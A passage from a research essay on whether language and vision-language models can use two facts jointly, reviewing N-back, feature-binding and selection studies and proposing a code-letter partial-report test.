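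This could prevent a model from using two facts together, however short they are. Suppose a text describes Ana and then Ben. If only one person at a time can be the current entity, the model might be able to report Ana's city when asked about her and Ben's when asked about him, but not use both at once. The finding doesn't establish that. A question about both people might make both sets of facts accessible, or the model might retrieve one city, keep the result and then retrieve the other. Testing whether it can do either requires questions that depend on both facts.

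## Do models fail to report together what they can report separately?

A test of whether a model can use two facts, P and Q, together needs three scores: how often the model gets P right when asked only about P, how often it gets Q right when asked only about Q, and how often it gets both right when the question needs both. Access unity fails if the first two scores are high and the third is much lower than we would expect from them.

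### What a failure would look like

Suppose a prompt contains several facts, including the colour of Ana's car and the day of Ben's exam. A model gives the right colour 95% of the time when asked only about the car, and the right day 94% of the time when asked only about the exam. If errors on the two facts are independent, the model should get both right about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.94) when asked for both. In a test with 200 prompts, chance typically moves the score by about two points, so a joint score of 88% would not be evidence that the model has trouble reporting the facts together, but a score of 50% would need an explanation.

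The errors might not be independent, but that makes little difference when the separate scores are so high. If the model never missed both facts in the same prompt, it would still get both right 89% of the time. If its errors overlapped as much as possible, it would get both right 94% of the time. So a joint score of 50% means that needing both facts made the model worse at using at least one of them. With separate scores of 60%, the joint score could be anywhere from 20% to 60% without any interference. A good test therefore uses contents that the model almost always gets right on their own. It also avoids yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%.

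A model that describes a red square and a blue circle wrongly might have any of three problems, and different questions can tell them apart:

- **A failure to encode.** The model never took in the circle's colour in a usable form, so it gets the colour wrong even when that is the only question.
- **A failure to bind.** The model can list the colours and the shapes, but it can't say which colour the square is, even when the question is only about the square.
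- **A limit on joint access.** The model can give the square's colour or the circle's colour, but it fails when it needs both.

Only the last of these is a failure of access unity. Access unity also covers reasoning and control, so researchers would need to test reports as well as comparisons and actions that depend on both facts.

### N-back tasks

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back task, in which a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N steps earlier. In the series k, t, k, the second k is a match in 2-back but not in 1-back. People get worse as N increases, and so do many language models.

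Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the cause of the working memory limit in very small transformers with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. For each N, they trained 50 models on 800 sequences of 24 letters. As N rose, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out. Models also tended to be more accurate when they put more weight on the letter N steps back. Gong and Zhang suggested that the spread of attention causes the limit. But most of their slightly larger models, with two layers or up to four heads per layer, scored over 95%. Gong and Zhang also cautioned against direct comparisons with full-sized language models.

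Some larger models fail for the simpler reason that they do the wrong task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the letter they were comparing with the current one. In 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time because it was doing 1-back instead. Gemma 2 27B started with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the sequence. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back. It still reached 72% in 10-back after seeing worked examples of every version from 1-back up. The weaker models' low scores are therefore weak evidence of their capacity.

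Gong has since revised the explanation based on the spread of attention. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and checked that few had drifted to another task. Their median sensitivity, where 0 is chance, fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.52 in 6-back. Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match the current one but are in the wrong position, such as three steps back in a 2-back task. In 2-back, the typical model called 79% of the nearest lures matches, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

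If the spread of attention caused the misses, the important heads should attend to the wrong position when a model misses a match. They did so in only 16% of misses in 2-back, and in 7–8% in 3-back and 4-back. In many of the other misses, the heads' output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

When models mistook lures for matches, the heads usually favoured the lure, as we would expect if they search for the current letter wherever it occurs. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could detect that the letter was in the wrong place. In 2-back, it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the typical model had mistaken for matches.

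Gong then changed the models' internal activity. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters the other items were raised it by 0.60. In Qwen2.5-14B, this removal raised sensitivity in 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's normal score in 2-back. Removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect. Even in the one-layer models, sharpening attention made performance worse for most values of N. Adding a second layer eliminated the decline in models with a suitable position encoding.

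So larger models can usually find the letter, but the identities of other letters interfere with the decision. Gong calls this a readout bottleneck. It is not clearly a limit on joint access, because the model has to compare only two letters, whatever N is. A higher N gives a person more letters to hold in memory, but a transformer has every earlier letter in its context regardless of N.

It isn't a failure to encode either, because the classifier could find the information. When the model fell for a lure, it had also represented the letter's position but didn't use it, although the error looks like a failure to bind the letter to its position. The results show that contents a model doesn't need can interfere with those it does, but not whether two contents it needs interfere with each other in the same way.

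Much larger models have trouble with interference too. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that, in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, retrieval accuracy falls steadily as the logarithm of the amount of interference rises. The paper interprets this as a sign of a finite capacity that doesn't depend on input length. But a model that confuses an item with competing items can get it wrong even when asked about that item alone, so this result isn't yet evidence that joint access is limited.

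### Objects in images

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four models that take images as well as text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models could always tell whether a green circle was present among up to 50 red ones. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

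So the number of objects alone wasn't the problem. The model could find the green circle by colour alone, but finding the green L required combining colour and shape. The models also counted well up to about five objects and much less accurately beyond that, but they did better when the objects differed in colour and shape. This variety shouldn't have helped if the models could simply represent a fixed number of objects.

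In a third task, the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They made more errors when objects shared features in a way that made mix-ups easier. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X, much like the illusory conjunctions people experience. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to bind features. The models also made more errors when scenes had more objects. This might reflect a limit on joint access, but larger scenes also contain more features to bind.

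One of their experiments comes closer to comparing separate and joint report. Each problem had three pairs of coloured shapes, shown either in one image or in three separate images, with twelve features in total. The models had to report either one feature of a particular object or all twelve features.

| Model | One feature, one image | All features, one image | One feature, separate images | All features, separate images |
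|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 95% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 81% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Only GPT-4v did worse when it had to report everything, and even this may not be a sign of interference. If an answer counted as correct only when all twelve features were right, independent errors at a rate of 5% would give a score of 0.95¹², or about 54%, far below GPT-4v's 85%. If the score was instead the share of features it got right, its accuracy did fall ten points, from 95% to 85%.

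GPT-4o and Gemini did better at reporting all the objects than at answering a question about one of them, which is the opposite of what a limit on joint access predicts. Perhaps listing all the objects is easier than finding the one in the question. GPT-4v did much better when the objects were in separate images. This fits a binding problem, but separate images may also have made each object easier to encode.

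*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) later looked inside a model, Qwen2-VL-7B, for the cause of such errors. The model received a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and had to describe the remaining one. It first worked out that object's position in the image, then used the position to retrieve its colour and shape.

With nine objects, the model was right 99% of the time when they all had different colours and shapes, but 89% when they shared features. With sixteen objects, it was right 79% of the time when features overlapped less and 59% when they overlapped more. The model represented positions less clearly when objects shared features. When the researchers replaced its representation of the missing object's position with an average from the easier images, its scores on the harder images rose to 94% and 70%, recovering about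 half of the loss.

The model must have encoded the features in those recovered cases, because it could retrieve them once it had a clearer position. This points to a failure to bind the features, or more exactly to find the object they belong to. The fall from 99% to 79% doesn't by itself show a limit on the number of objects the model can handle, because adding objects made the task harder in other ways too. The easier images with sixteen objects used only nine colours and nine shapes, so some objects had to share features. The model also had to keep track of which objects the caption had already mentioned.

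More recent models still have trouble with binding, according to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026). The paper describes a way to measure how much binding information a model's internal representations contain. This could show whether a model never paired a colour with a shape, or paired them but failed to use the pairing.

### Selecting one object at a time

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) studied how changing the question affects which objects become accessible. They adapted the Jacobian lens to nine vision-language models from three families. In their main experiment on selection, a model saw a scene with three chosen objects and answered a question about one of them, identified by its colour, position or surroundings rather than its name. Huang and Wang checked whether the lens ranked that object's name above the other two just before the answer.

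They repeated this for each object in 100 scenes. A scene counted as a success at a layer only if the right object ranked first under all three questions, so a model that ranked the objects in the same order every time would score zero. In Qwen3-VL-8B, scores were near zero in the early layers of the language part of the model and rose sharply in the middle layers. Scores rose much less when a grey image replaced the scene, so the model wasn't just guessing from the question. The other models also became more selective in their middle layers, though to different degrees.

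This is good evidence that a question can determine which content is most accessible, but it doesn't show a failure to encode or bind. In one example, asking about the object on the left brought out "cup" and its colour, "blue", while asking about the object on the right brought out "book" and "yellow".

The score doesn't show a limit on joint access either, because it depends only on the order of the three names, and one name has to come first even if the model could use all three. In another example, a question about the distant part of a scene made both "cat" and "tree" more accessible, so selecting one content doesn't always make the others less accessible. To test joint access, researchers could keep the same scenes and ask questions that depend on two of the three objects.

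Huang and Wang also had a model describe a kite, a cat and a suitcase in one sentence. It named all three, one after another, and each name tended to become more accessible before the model wrote it. The sentence therefore doesn't show that all three were ever available at the same time.

### A partial-report test for transformers

Sperling kept the card the same and varied how much of it people had to report. A test for a transformer could likewise keep a list of facts the same and vary how many of them the answer depends on. If the prompt stays the same length, longer text can't explain a lower score.

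In an invented version, a prompt lists several people's favourite colours, each from a set of four. It then gives a table of sixteen code letters, in which Ana's colour determines the row and Ben's the column. The model has to answer with the letter in that row and column. For other questions, it has to give only Ana's colour or only Ben's.

Wrong answers in this test help show how a model is failing. A model that guesses blindly is right about 6% of the time. A model that uses Ana's colour and guesses Ben's is right 25% of the time, and its answers are always in the correct row. A model that uses one of the two colours at random, but never both, is also right 25% of the time, but its answers are in the correct row 62.5% of the time and in the correct column just as often. A model that mixes up whose colour is whose gives the letter found by swapping the row and column, which would indicate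 a binding error.

The letters in Sperling's experiment disappeared, but a transformer can return to its prompt for every new token, so it could answer "red and blue" one colour at a time. Requiring it to answer with a single code letter prevents this, because both colours have to affect the same token.

Researchers could also imitate the vanishing card by blocking attention to the list from the start of the question onwards. The model would then have to rely on whatever it had copied to positions between the list and the question. This would measure how much those positions hold, which may be less than the model can access without the block. Blocking attention could also disrupt the model in other ways, which researchers could check for by asking about single facts under the same block and, separately, by blocking the same amount of irrelevant text.

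A single token limits the size of the answer. Two facts with four possible values each contain much less information than the rows of letters on Sperling's cards, so a model might combine them easily and still fail with larger contents. A test could use more facts. Four yes-or-no facts have sixteen combinations, as do two facts with four values each, and eight yes-or-no facts have 256. If the model gets each fact right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get all four facts right 92% of the time and all eight right 85% of the time.

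Larger tables are also harder to use, so a low score might not reflect a failure of joint access. A control could use a table of the same size that depends on only one fact, such as which of sixteen cities a person lives in. If the model can use that table but not the one for two colours, looking up a code isn't the problem. Combining facts may still take more layers than using one, so researchers should also try simpler combinations, such as asking which of two people has the larger number.

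The code letter depends on both answers together, whereas equal scores for "red" and "blue" as a single token might only represent alternatives. Looking for both answers in those scores might be easier, but it would not settle whether the model can combine them. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) found that language models can work on several different tasks at once when the prompt contains examples of each.

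**Written reasoning can create joint access.** In the searching and counting tasks, Campbell and colleagues prompted the models to describe each object before answering, so the final answers don't show what the models could access together before they wrote the descriptions.

The simplest control is to make the code letter the first token the model writes and compare its scores for the possible letters. Gong used this kind of scoring for "match" and "no match". A second version should let the model reason in writing. If it fails at the first token but succeeds after writing down both colours, then it had encoded both colours and whose they were, but could not use them together without first writing them down. That might be due to limited capacity or to too few layers for the calculation.

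**The model may not understand the task.** Hu and Lewis found that a model may follow a simpler rule than the one in its instructions. Researchers should give worked examples and check whether the errors fit another rule, such as always reading the first row of the table.

If the joint score is still low after these controls, an intervention like Gong's could help explain why. Researchers could weaken the representation of Ben's colour at the final position and see whether the model then uses Ana's colour more reliably, then do the reverse. If the model uses each colour more reliably when the other is weakened, the two are interfering with each other, as the third condition of the working test requires. The J-space experiment with arithmetic and a second concept found interference between two tasks, but this intervention would show whether interference keeps a model from using two facts together.
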